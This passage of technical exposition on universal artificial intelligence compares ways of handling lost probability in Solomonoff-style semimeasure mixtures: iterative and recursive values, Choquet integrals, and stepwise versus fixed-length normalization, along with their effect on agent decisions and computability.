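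Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the value of always taking action 2 can be anywhere from 2/3 to 2, depending on which measure in the core is used. The Choquet integral equals the lowest of these values, but another rule could use the highest or one in between. They mention a philosophically justified normalization as a possible alternative.

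### Normalization

Normalization rescales the one-step probabilities for each action so that they add up to 1:

ξ_norm(e_t | h a_t) = ξ(e_t | h a_t) / (1 − L_ξ(h a_t)).

In the example, the only possible percept after action 2 has probability 1/2, so its normalized probability is 1. Always taking action 2 is then worth 2. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 under every treatment, but the value of action 2 ranges from 0 to 2:

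| Treatment of the missing probability | What a history that stops is worth | Always taking action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative value | Nothing | 0 |
| Recursive value | The rewards so far | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral, lowest reward 0 | The rewards so far, then 0 per round | 2/3 |
| Choquet integral, lowest reward 1 | The rewards so far, then 1 per round | 4/3 |
| Normalization | It has no weight | 2 |

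Normalizing amounts to assuming that a percept will arrive. Suppose two hypotheses have weight 1/2 each. After a certain action, the first assigns probability 1/2 to reward 2 and leaves the other 1/2 unassigned, while the second assigns probability 1 to reward 1. The mixture gives rewards 2 and 1 probabilities of 1/4 and 1/2, which normalize to 1/3 and 2/3. Conditioning on the arrival of a percept gives the same numbers. It lowers the first hypothesis's weight to 1/3, and each hypothesis then assigns probability 1 to its own reward.

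If the first hypothesis is a program that got stuck while the world went on, normalizing is the right correction. The convergence theorems assume that the true environment always returns a percept, so any loss in ξ is an error under that assumption. Normalized M also learns patterns that M can miss. But if the loss reflects a real danger, a normalizing agent ignores that danger. In the example, the agent would always take action 2 and survive ten rounds with probability below one in a thousand. If the environment is safe, ξ's loss tends to 0 along the agent's own history, so whether the agent normalizes matters less and less there. It may matter indefinitely for actions the agent hasn't tried.

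Normalization preserves dominance because each step divides by a number no greater than 1, so ξ_norm is at least as large as ξ on every history, as Leike and Hutter point out. The bound on the total prediction error therefore still holds. *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* makes the same argument for M and notes that the predictions may converge faster or slower than they would without normalization.

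ξ_norm can no longer be approximated from below, because this is impossible for any prior that dominates all computable environments without losing probability. However, ξ_norm is still limit computable.

Solomonoff used and defended the stepwise method, and Lattimore and colleagues consider it the most attractive way to normalize. For sequences, *Learning Universal Predictors* also describes dividing by the total probability of all strings of a fixed length n, but the result then depends on n.

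For agents, this second method has a more serious problem. Suppose the first percept is a fair coin toss. If the percept is 0 and the agent's second action is 2, the interaction ends with probability 1/2. In all other cases it continues. If we rescale over two rounds, the first percept is 0 with probability 1/3 when the second action is 2, and with probability 1/2 when the second action is 1. The first percept therefore depends on a later action, which violates the chronological condition. Under stepwise normalization, the first percept is 0 with probability 1/2 in both cases.

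Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts a limit-computable prior should normalize M instead of mixing all limit-computable measures. One answer is that the larger mixture would not itself be limit computable. His other alternative is to mix only the computable measures. This is harder to dismiss, because the mixture can be limit computable without losing any probability, and it assumes only that the data come from a computable measure.
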